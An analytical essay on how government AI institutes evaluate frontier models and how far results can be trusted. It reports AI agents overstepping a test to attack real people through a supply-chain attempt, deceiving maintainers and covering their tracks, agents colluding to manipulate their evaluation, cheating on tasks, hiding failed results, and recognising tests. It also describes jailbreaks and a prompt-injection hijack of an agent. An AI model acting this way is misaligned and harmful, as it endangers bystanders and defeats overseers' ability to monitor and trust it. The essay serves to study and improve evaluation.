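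A low success rate per attempt can also mean a high chance of success over many attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An official who reads "5%" therefore needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but an average of 5% could also come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In that case, retrying a task would not help. Only the results for each task can distinguish the two cases.

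Repeated attempts are easy to miscount for the same reason. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks produce 200 results, but they give less information than attempts at 200 different tasks. In 2025 AISI released HiBayES, a statistical tool that accounts for how answers are grouped within tasks and tasks within subjects. The Network's advice on elicitation is also hard to apply to small tests. If the testers kept only a quarter of 40 tasks for the final run and the model passed 3 of those 10, the interval would run from about 10% to 60%. The Network says, however, that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more.

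More precise results cost more money, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens. Testers normally decide in advance how often to repeat every task, so they keep paying for repeats after the results are clear. AISI's free tool optstop checks results as they come in and stops where more testing would add little.

The tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability (97% by default) if the statistical assumptions hold. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a target width, such as 5 points, or when new results barely narrow it any further. The tool applies these rules to repeats of one task and to groups of tasks. When the success rate seems to be below 1%, it treats the interval as five times its actual width, so that testing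 continues longer and is more likely to catch a rare success.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, and each task was to be run ten times. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 planned runs, while changing the final score by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It saved an average of 73% of runs on pass/fail tests and 95% on tests with continuous scores, because a pass or fail carries less information than a continuous score. Institutes could therefore save money by awarding partial marks where a task allows it.

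These are good results for a cost-saving tool, but they come from one experimental design and public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing. Institutes will want to see the same savings on hacking tasks that take an agent hours. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch checked separately. In a simulation of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval can still miss the true value, so I would not rely on early stopping alone to rule out a rare and dangerous ability.

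### Human baselines

A pass rate of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. The AI Security Institute often compares its results with human performance, which a minister can understand without knowing anything about benchmarks. It reports that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience.

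Comparing a model with human experts is useful only if the experts' performance is measured well. NAAIMES advises that human baselines should also be statistically robust, but experts are expensive, so testers are tempted to use few of them. Testers also have to decide how much time the experts get and whether they can use the internet. Spending on the model matters too, because a model that matches an expert for ten dollars is a more urgent problem than one that needs ten thousand. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, argues that a raw score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

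METR also expects many human comparisons to stop being useful as models become very good. Once a model beats all the experts on a test, their scores can't show how much further it has improved. Time horizons postpone this problem because testers can set longer tasks, but the time a task takes people is only a rough proxy for its difficulty. AISI compared 211 software tasks with 78 cyber tasks and found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. Agents need thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has not tested it in other fields. Testers can still use it to estimate whether a budget gives a model any real chance at a long task.

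To assess misuse risk, officials may need to know how much a model adds to what people can already do. A model that outscores experts might add little to what a beginner can find with a search engine. Uplift studies test this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only their usual resources, such as an internet search.

### Realism

Testers usually run a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that prevents it from doing damage outside. Sandboxes are simpler than the real world, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a sandboxed score can as easily overstate a model's real ability as understate it. For example, hacking is easier on a practice network without defenders and harder in a sandbox without the tools that hackers normally use.

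Testers have responded with more elaborate scenarios. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) explains that early cyber benchmarks set isolated puzzles, while newer ones ask for things like reaching a restricted network. The UK institute's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model the institute tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But it is a single scenario, so success there is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed against other networks. An institute with a fixed budget has to choose between a few realistic tests and many simple ones, and it loses some precision if it chooses realism.

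Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out what a capable attacker could do. In July 2026, agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations. The public doesn't get the models in this state, so reports to ministers need to make clear whether they are describing the models' underlying ability, which these tests measure, or the product on sale.

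Members of the International Network agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists how to do this as an unsolved question. A paper on this question by Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic environments and representative data, and how to judge both a system's result and the way the system reached it.

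### Contamination of test data

Developers train models on text that may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. A model can then score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented this contamination across widely used tests.

They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. *One Capability or Many?* cites a study that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, tests meant to be challenging for years now last only months. A high score may come from real ability, from memory or from both. Testers can check by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the score drops sharply, the original score probably came from memory.

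Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks with new questions every month, software that generates questions during the test, and secret question sets under strict access controls. The secret sets suit government bodies, which are used to keeping secrets, but outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Canada's institute addressed what evaluators should disclose in a paper for the Network, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, while holding back dangerous data and details of how to defeat safeguards. Institutes could also inspect one another's secret questions to get at least a second opinion.

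A model can look for answers during a test even if the test was kept secret beforehand. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it. Testers who allow access to make a cyber test realistic have to accept a greater risk of cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the result a poor guide to what the model will do after release.

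Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions designed to reveal how the model classed each one. The study's main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

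Even this measurement has problems. Using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in the answers, though it should have made no difference. Li and colleagues now choose questions for each model and partly correct for the origin of the transcripts. They also stress that they measured an ability. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it.

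Some models say, unprompted, that they may be being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. In other experiments, models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness, which is evidence that it can affect how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model spoke so often of being tested.

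A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it hasn't. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any awareness of testing that models express, and says that measuring unexpressed awareness is still a research problem. Testers can try to remove clues that a model is being tested, but this is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that, despite countermeasures, worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it and the identity of one of the operators. The institute has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

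All this affects some results more than others. If a model completes a difficult attack and the transcript shows no cheating, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. Good conduct throughout an honesty test is weaker evidence that a model is honest, and failure at a task it had reason to fail is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Shared tools and guidance

The institutes' most practical contribution to this science may be software. AISI released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. Inspect gives the model its tasks and tools, runs the conversation, scores the answers and keeps a log. Another laboratory can run the same code to check whether it gets the same result. AISI later added ready-made evaluations, tools for building sandboxes, and a program called Scout for analysing transcripts. In October 2026 it released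 Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did in a long test.

Other researchers can build on existing evaluation tools. EvalDetectBench works with any test written for Inspect, and AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how to connect other tools that skip unnecessary runs, as optstop does. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot because evaluators who write all their own code make more mistakes. But a fault in a popular framework could affect many evaluations.

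The Network's written guidance has grown out of meetings. CAISI hosted members and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) says the consensus there reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. By February the members had agreed that evaluators should set their objectives beforehand, make results repeatable and report uncertainty. They had not settled what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose or how flexible a standard report template should be.

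The best-practice document, which the Network completed around its July meeting in Seoul, turns these principles into instructions. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, record every setting and check automated graders against human judgement. The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how models tend to behave. An institute concerned with severe risks depends most on those evaluations. The omission makes some sense in a first guide for independent evaluators, many of them new to the work, and the Network plans to give particular attention to agents next.

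### From a score to a judgement of risk

The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results, which is what an official needs most. Some evaluators use a risk model, an explanation of how the ability they measure could lead to harm. In the hacking example, somebody would have to want to attack, get past the model's safeguards, find a target with suitable weaknesses and avoid being caught. The pass rate is evidence about only part of that process. The 64% chance over 20 attempts is alarming if attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices them, but much less so if the first failure alerts the defenders.

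As of February, the Network's members had not agreed whether evaluations should always use risk models, since some tests only compare AI models on public benchmarks. In its paper for the Network, France's national institute suggests a simpler starting point, which is to establish what decision the evaluation will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Evaluators can then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. The ministry in the earlier example already knows enough to act if it would demand stronger safeguards at both 16% and 44%.

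Sometimes a score is too uncertain to use, but somebody still has to make a judgement. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% reliability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400).

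METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This approach is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those other scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

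METR found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and traditional pre-deployment testing does not give them that access.

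## What have government evaluations found, and where have they gone wrong?

Most published government testing comes from Britain. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brought together two years of results. The report was meant to show general trends, so it does not compare named models. Readers can see how fast abilities have grown, but they can't check a company's claims about a particular product.

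| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
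| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above them |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% |

The comparisons with experts are easy to misread. The biology questions were meant to be hard, and the PhD holders scored only 38% on them, so a model that did 60% better still scored about 61%. A model that gets four in ten questions wrong could mislead a beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong.

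A study of uplift came closer to the question ministers care about. People without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with the model (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible plans, for example, about 54% of the model group would have done so. The institute also had some AI-written plans carried out in a laboratory to check whether plans that scored well worked in practice. In its laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, although the keenest novices may simply have asked more questions.

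The tests also found that models could fetch the genetic sequences for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to assemble them in the right order. Models sometimes underperformed on purpose when testers told them to, but the institute had no evidence that they did this or tried to copy themselves without being told to.

By late October 2026 AISI had listed no second edition of the report. It was publishing newer results one test at a time.

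### Safeguards and the flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence that government testing changes anything comes from work on safeguards. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. With the cooperation of the leading companies, the UK institute's testers tried to get past the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

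The AI Security Institute reported a roughly 40-fold increase in the effort needed to break models' protections against biological misuse. The figure comes from comparing two models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's protections took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. The two attacks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%.

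Two models are a small sample, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Other recent systems fell to basic, widely known jailbreaks, and safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. The hours of expert labour an attack takes also depend on who does the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so those hours may soon be a poor guide to how difficult an attack is.

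The institute's work on GPT-5 shows how such findings reach a developer. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had started testing its safeguards against biological misuse that May, three months before GPT-5 came out. The testers had unusually deep access, including to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for dangerous content. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and training its filters further.

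In the same account, OpenAI said that CAISI had also found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI got round those protections by combining the flaws with hostile instructions fed to the agent. It could then take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

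There is good evidence that institutes find real problems and that developers fix them. It is much harder to show that this has prevented any harm. That would require evidence that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's staff or a friendly researcher did, and would then have used it successfully. Nobody has published such evidence for GPT-5 or ChatGPT Agent. Most security work has the same difficulty, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean there was no benefit, but a government shouldn't count each repaired flaw as an attack prevented.

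Institutes could narrow the gap by recording, for each flaw, whether the developer already knew of it, how long the repair took, whether the attack still worked afterwards, and whether the developer's logs showed anyone else trying it. These records would show which flaws only a state tester found and which would have come out anyway, though they would not prove that the testing averted harm.

### Cyber tests in 2026

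At the end of 2025 the UK institute reported that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. It tested them on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find its own way to a target. On one nine-stage range, success rates were low from the second stage on.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users, including AISI, because of its skill at finding software flaws. AISI found continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

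Ministers used the Mythos result almost at once. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes that they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The institute's evaluation worked as an early warning should, reaching the government while most attackers still had no access to the model. The institute can't take credit for that restricted access, because Anthropic had already decided on it. It is not known how many businesses improved their defences because of the letter.

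In the newest result, from 1 December, two models solved a practice network that had no deliberately planted way in. This answers an old objection to such tests, that practice networks may be easier than real ones because designers usually plant the weaknesses a model is supposed to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved the network, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network whose design had passed a security review. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what a model can do for somebody who gets past the safeguards or has a model without any.

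A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are useful warnings for a company choosing a model. They also suited CAISI's parent department, which wanted the world to buy American AI, and that is a good reason for another country's institute to repeat such comparisons.

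The assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had that advantage. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint evaluation, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. The two bodies had worked together in late 2024 on pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Although the Kimi K3 evaluation found no flaw for the developer to fix, it was useful because it showed two governments roughly where a foreign competitor stood, based on evidence both had examined.

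These cases give CAISI a respectable record, but a limited one compared with Britain's. The public learned of CAISI's clearest success from OpenAI, and outsiders can't judge the tests that CAISI doesn't publish.

### The testing incident of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the UK institute's tests of model behaviour had been fairly reassuring. In one set, four frontier models played the role of coding assistants at an AI company, and the testers found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. A problem then emerged in a test designed to measure ability rather than behaviour.

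On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had followed common practice by connecting the agents to the open internet, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and by switching off the developers' cyber filters.

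According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos runs, or about one in five, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

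In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it left hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them.

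The attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in a secure environment. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The institute warned GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. It also removed what the agents had left behind, and it disclosed the incident within a week. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* criticised the loss of control but called the institute's 35-page technical report "admirably thorough".

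### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, which may well push a model towards forbidden methods. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because some agents broke out of the task even when they had all they needed to solve it properly. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the technical report gives five possible factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

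A more charitable explanation is that the agents thought everything was part of the exercise. The institute's first report left this open because the evidence was mixed. An agent that edits its posts to look harmless seems to know that it is doing wrong, but a model acting out a fictional attack might also hide what it was doing. In October AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, and Anthropic planned its own assessment.

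If the agents mistook real people for part of the exercise, clearer information about where the test ended might have stopped them. If they recognised that the people were real and carried on, their developers' safety training had failed, which testers can't fix.

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cyber tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In a larger failure at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and some 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the UK institute's later letter to the prime minister.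 OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The UK institute caught its own incident, though through general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test.

### How to contain and supervise a test

The agents in the British incident used internet access that the testers had given them. None broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's systems. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, so the decision to grant internet access is the most important one to change. The AI Security Institute says that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building controls that limit what an agent can reach.

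This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, but perhaps less so than it seems. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, testers can copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand. If a test needs live access, they can allow only a short list of sites. They can also stop agents from posting anything publicly, which would have prevented most of what happened in July, including the messages between runs.

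Supervision is harder. The institute is introducing monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block an action. People can't read everything that hundreds of agents do, so other AI systems will do much of the monitoring, and they make mistakes too. Reviews afterwards can cover far more material. To look for further incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none of similar severity beyond the four it knew about. This kind of review can show how far a problem spread, but it can't stop a message that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

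Clearer instructions would be easy to add. The institute had assumed that models with safety training didn't need a warning against deceiving outsiders. But every model in the institute's July study of cheating sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, so I'd use written rules in addition to hard limits, not in place of them. Checking beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution would remove another known cause of rule-breaking.

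Testers can also simulate the outside world. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it with a tool that uses language models to simulate the network, the websites and the people, so no action could reach a real target. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model, again with its cyber filters off, attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. The rate was 29.2%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). In two months the institute had turned its own accident into a test it could run on a new model before release. A model may notice the simulation, however, so the 29.2% rate can't be used to predict what it would do to real people.

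An institute that runs dangerous tests also needs somebody to check its work. The UK's AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and it began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Developers now face pressure to report incidents quickly and in detail, and a state tester is in a much stronger position to ask this of them if it does the same.

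### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November the UK institute's directors gave the government a much broader warning in a four-page letter. Andy Burnham had the letter published the next day. Its main judgement, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, rests on three kinds of evidence, some more trustworthy than others.

OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). These numbers show a rapid change in how the companies work. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the models improve, because agents can spend days on work that turns out not to matter.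 On the speed of improvement, the directors cited METR's estimate, based on internal company data, that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

In the institute's own tests of oversight, staff used GPT-6.2 Astra to check transcripts of another model's work for known safety violations. It missed 19% of the violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. GPT-6.2 Astra also hid failed results from reviewers, and it suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. These findings matter because companies rely on AI monitors. Anthropic's internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, and people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its automated system flagged.

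The third kind is a forecast about whether control will fail on the current course. No evaluation can measure that, and the directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about it. They were firmer about the present. According to Faisal, they wrote that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. That claim is easier to defend, and the July incident illustrates it well.

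This is a sensible way to advise a prime minister. The directors gave a clear judgement without waiting for proof and said how unsure they were. Publication then let outsiders examine the reasoning. A reader in a hurry could still think the institute had measured the speed-up itself, when the figures came from companies and METR. Such advice would be stronger if it marked each figure as measured by the institute, supplied by a company or estimated by someone else.

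The Prime Minister's Office quickly announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. He also promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, with the goal of a "Manchester Compact". Besides the letter, he faced pressure from a cyberattack that had just forced services at the pensions ministry offline.

The institute's position is awkward because it publishes unflattering results about companies whose cooperation it needs. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which it could do because access is voluntary. According to the letter, companies also use their most capable models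 internally for months, partly to build the next generation, before any state tester sees them. Even a well-run test just before release comes after those months of use.

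## Should evaluation science come before an institute's other work?

An institute's specialists can test new models, study how far the tests should be trusted, work on safeguards, write guidance or help regulators. Few institutes have enough people to do all of this well, and several advisers think improving evaluation methods should come first.

The clearest call to give evaluation science priority, and one of the oldest, came from NAIAC in December 2023. It wrote that, "first and foremost", the new American institute needed enough resources for research to "pioneer the advances needed in measurement, evaluation, and assurance". (Assurance means giving people good grounds to trust a system.) The committee's suggestions on standards, audits and other duties came afterwards. It was ranking needs, and it did not ask the institute to delay testing until the science improved.

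The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Regulation* (2024), made a narrower request, asking the British institute for a unit of statisticians and data scientists "dedicated to developing new evaluation methodologies". Other advisers list evaluation first, which is weak evidence that they rank it above other work. *AI Safety Institutes* includes improving evaluation tools in the first of three functions, and the Federation of American Scientists lists the science of evaluations and of how abilities grow with model size first among three research challenges.

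Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* compares AI evaluation with product testing. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to see when the material fails, and aeroplanes go through much harder tests. Apollo wants AI evaluations to become as predictive as these tests, but presents its post as a call for action rather than a plan.

Some of these advisers would benefit from their own advice. Statisticians asked for a unit staffed by statisticians, and Apollo's work is evaluating models. Their advice still deserves consideration, but because of this interest, the quality of the argument matters more than the number of advisers who support it.

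### The argument and its premises

None of these texts sets out the whole argument, but together their reasons come to this:

1. Standards, risk thresholds and laws on AI depend on measurements of what AI systems do.
2. Present measurements are weak.
3. Developers and academics invest too little in better ones.
4. A government institute is well placed to fill the gap, so a new one adds most by doing so.

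Only some rules depend on measuring what a model can do. If a law requires stronger safeguards once a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, someone has to measure that help. A law that requires developers to report incidents or protect their models from theft needs no such test. Thresholds for computing power fall in between, because developers can count the computing they used, but only evaluations can show whether that amount is a good guide to danger. A government that plans to start with reporting and security rules therefore has less reason to wait for better evaluations than one that plans to regulate models by what they can do.

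Three of CAISI's own staff, Keller, Steed and Bergman, write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Their long list of open questions includes how well tests before release predict what a system does afterwards, which is the main thing a minister would want to know.

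Still, how much the weakness of evaluation science matters depends on what somebody wants to conclude. When testers find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it without a theory of measurement. The weakness matters more when a government wants to know that a model is safe, or how it will act when nobody is watching. The UK institute made this criticism of research on "scheming", in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. According to Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the institute published a paper asking researchers to use proper control conditions, define what they were testing, avoid relying on anecdotes and not exaggerate. Some researchers said they had raised these problems for years, while others complained privately that the paper missed the point. Mayne thinks the recommendations themselves are hard to argue with,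 and suspects that people disagree about how far the criticisms apply.

The claim of underinvestment rests mostly on incentives. A better test helps every developer, including those that paid nothing towards it, so a company will spend less on it than the test is worth to the public. A company may also prefer a flattering test. Sarma and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

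Academics publish hundreds of benchmarks, often without checking their validity, so there is a greater shortage of people to check existing tests than of new tests. None of the advisers estimates how much companies and universities spend on methods, or how much would be enough. It is reasonable to infer that they spend too little, but nobody has measured the shortfall.

The claim that governments should fill the gap is the hardest to defend. A university can invent a statistical method or find the faults in a benchmark just as well as a state body can. But an institute has some advantages that a university usually lacks: early access to models, secret knowledge about weapons, and enough standing to bring rival companies together. These are a reason for institutes to develop methods that depend on them, such as ways to measure whether a model helps somebody make a weapon, but not to take on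 all research on evaluation.

RSS offers a precedent from medicine. In the early 1990s public bodies were paying for many trials of treatments, but Britain had no clear centre of expertise in weighing evidence on costs and benefits. In 1993 the health service set up its Health Technology Assessment Programme, which RSS credits with making the country a world leader in evaluating healthcare. The programme is a good precedent for public funding, but it gives weaker support for putting methods first, because its purpose was to supply research on actual treatments for the people who used and managed them. The comparison is also limited because developers replace or alter their models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same for years.

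Testing is also how testers discover what is wrong with their methods. The UK AISI had started testing companies' unreleased models by early 2024, within months of its creation. In October 2024 it still called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". By running a great many tests and reading the transcripts, it later found that the usual limits on computing power hid much of what models could do, and that agents cheated. An institute that worked only on methods would have been less likely to notice either problem. So the argument supports reserving a share of an institute's effort for methods from the start, but not finishing them before testing begins.

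### What the priority would mean in practice

None of the advisers says what share of the staff should work on methods. RSS's idea of a separate unit matters more than the exact number, because the developer chooses the launch date and urgent tests will usually take priority over slower research. An institute with 40 technical staff might assign ten to methods and let managers borrow them only in an emergency. The ten would still need to see real tests, so some could spend a few months at a time with the testing teams.

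Grants can pay for work that doesn't require secrets or early access. NAIAC cited one example of how to divide money, the US National Institutes of Health, which spends 83% of its budget on outside grants, 11% on its own researchers and 6% on administration. A new AI institute could hardly copy that split, since it needs enough experts of its own to judge the applications, but it could still have most methods research done elsewhere. The UK institute's grants go to research into solutions in general, so an institute that puts evaluation science first would want to set aside money for methods.

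Shared tools spread the benefit further. RSS praised the UK institute's Inspect software, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of the software behind its evaluations. To test whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent, CAISI built a copy of an office system, with email and documents, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then published the improved code, according to NIST. CAISI's agreements with METR, Scale, universities and others also give it access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it has improved, an arrangement that a university working alone would struggle to make.

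Replicating results takes fewer resources than inventing new tests, though it brings researchers less credit. A second team would rerun the test behind an important result with different prompts and a different grading method, and publish whatever it found. If a model's alarming behaviour disappeared when the team reworded one instruction, ministers would want to know before acting on the original result. An institute could make replication routine by agreeing to repeat a few of each year's most influential safety studies.

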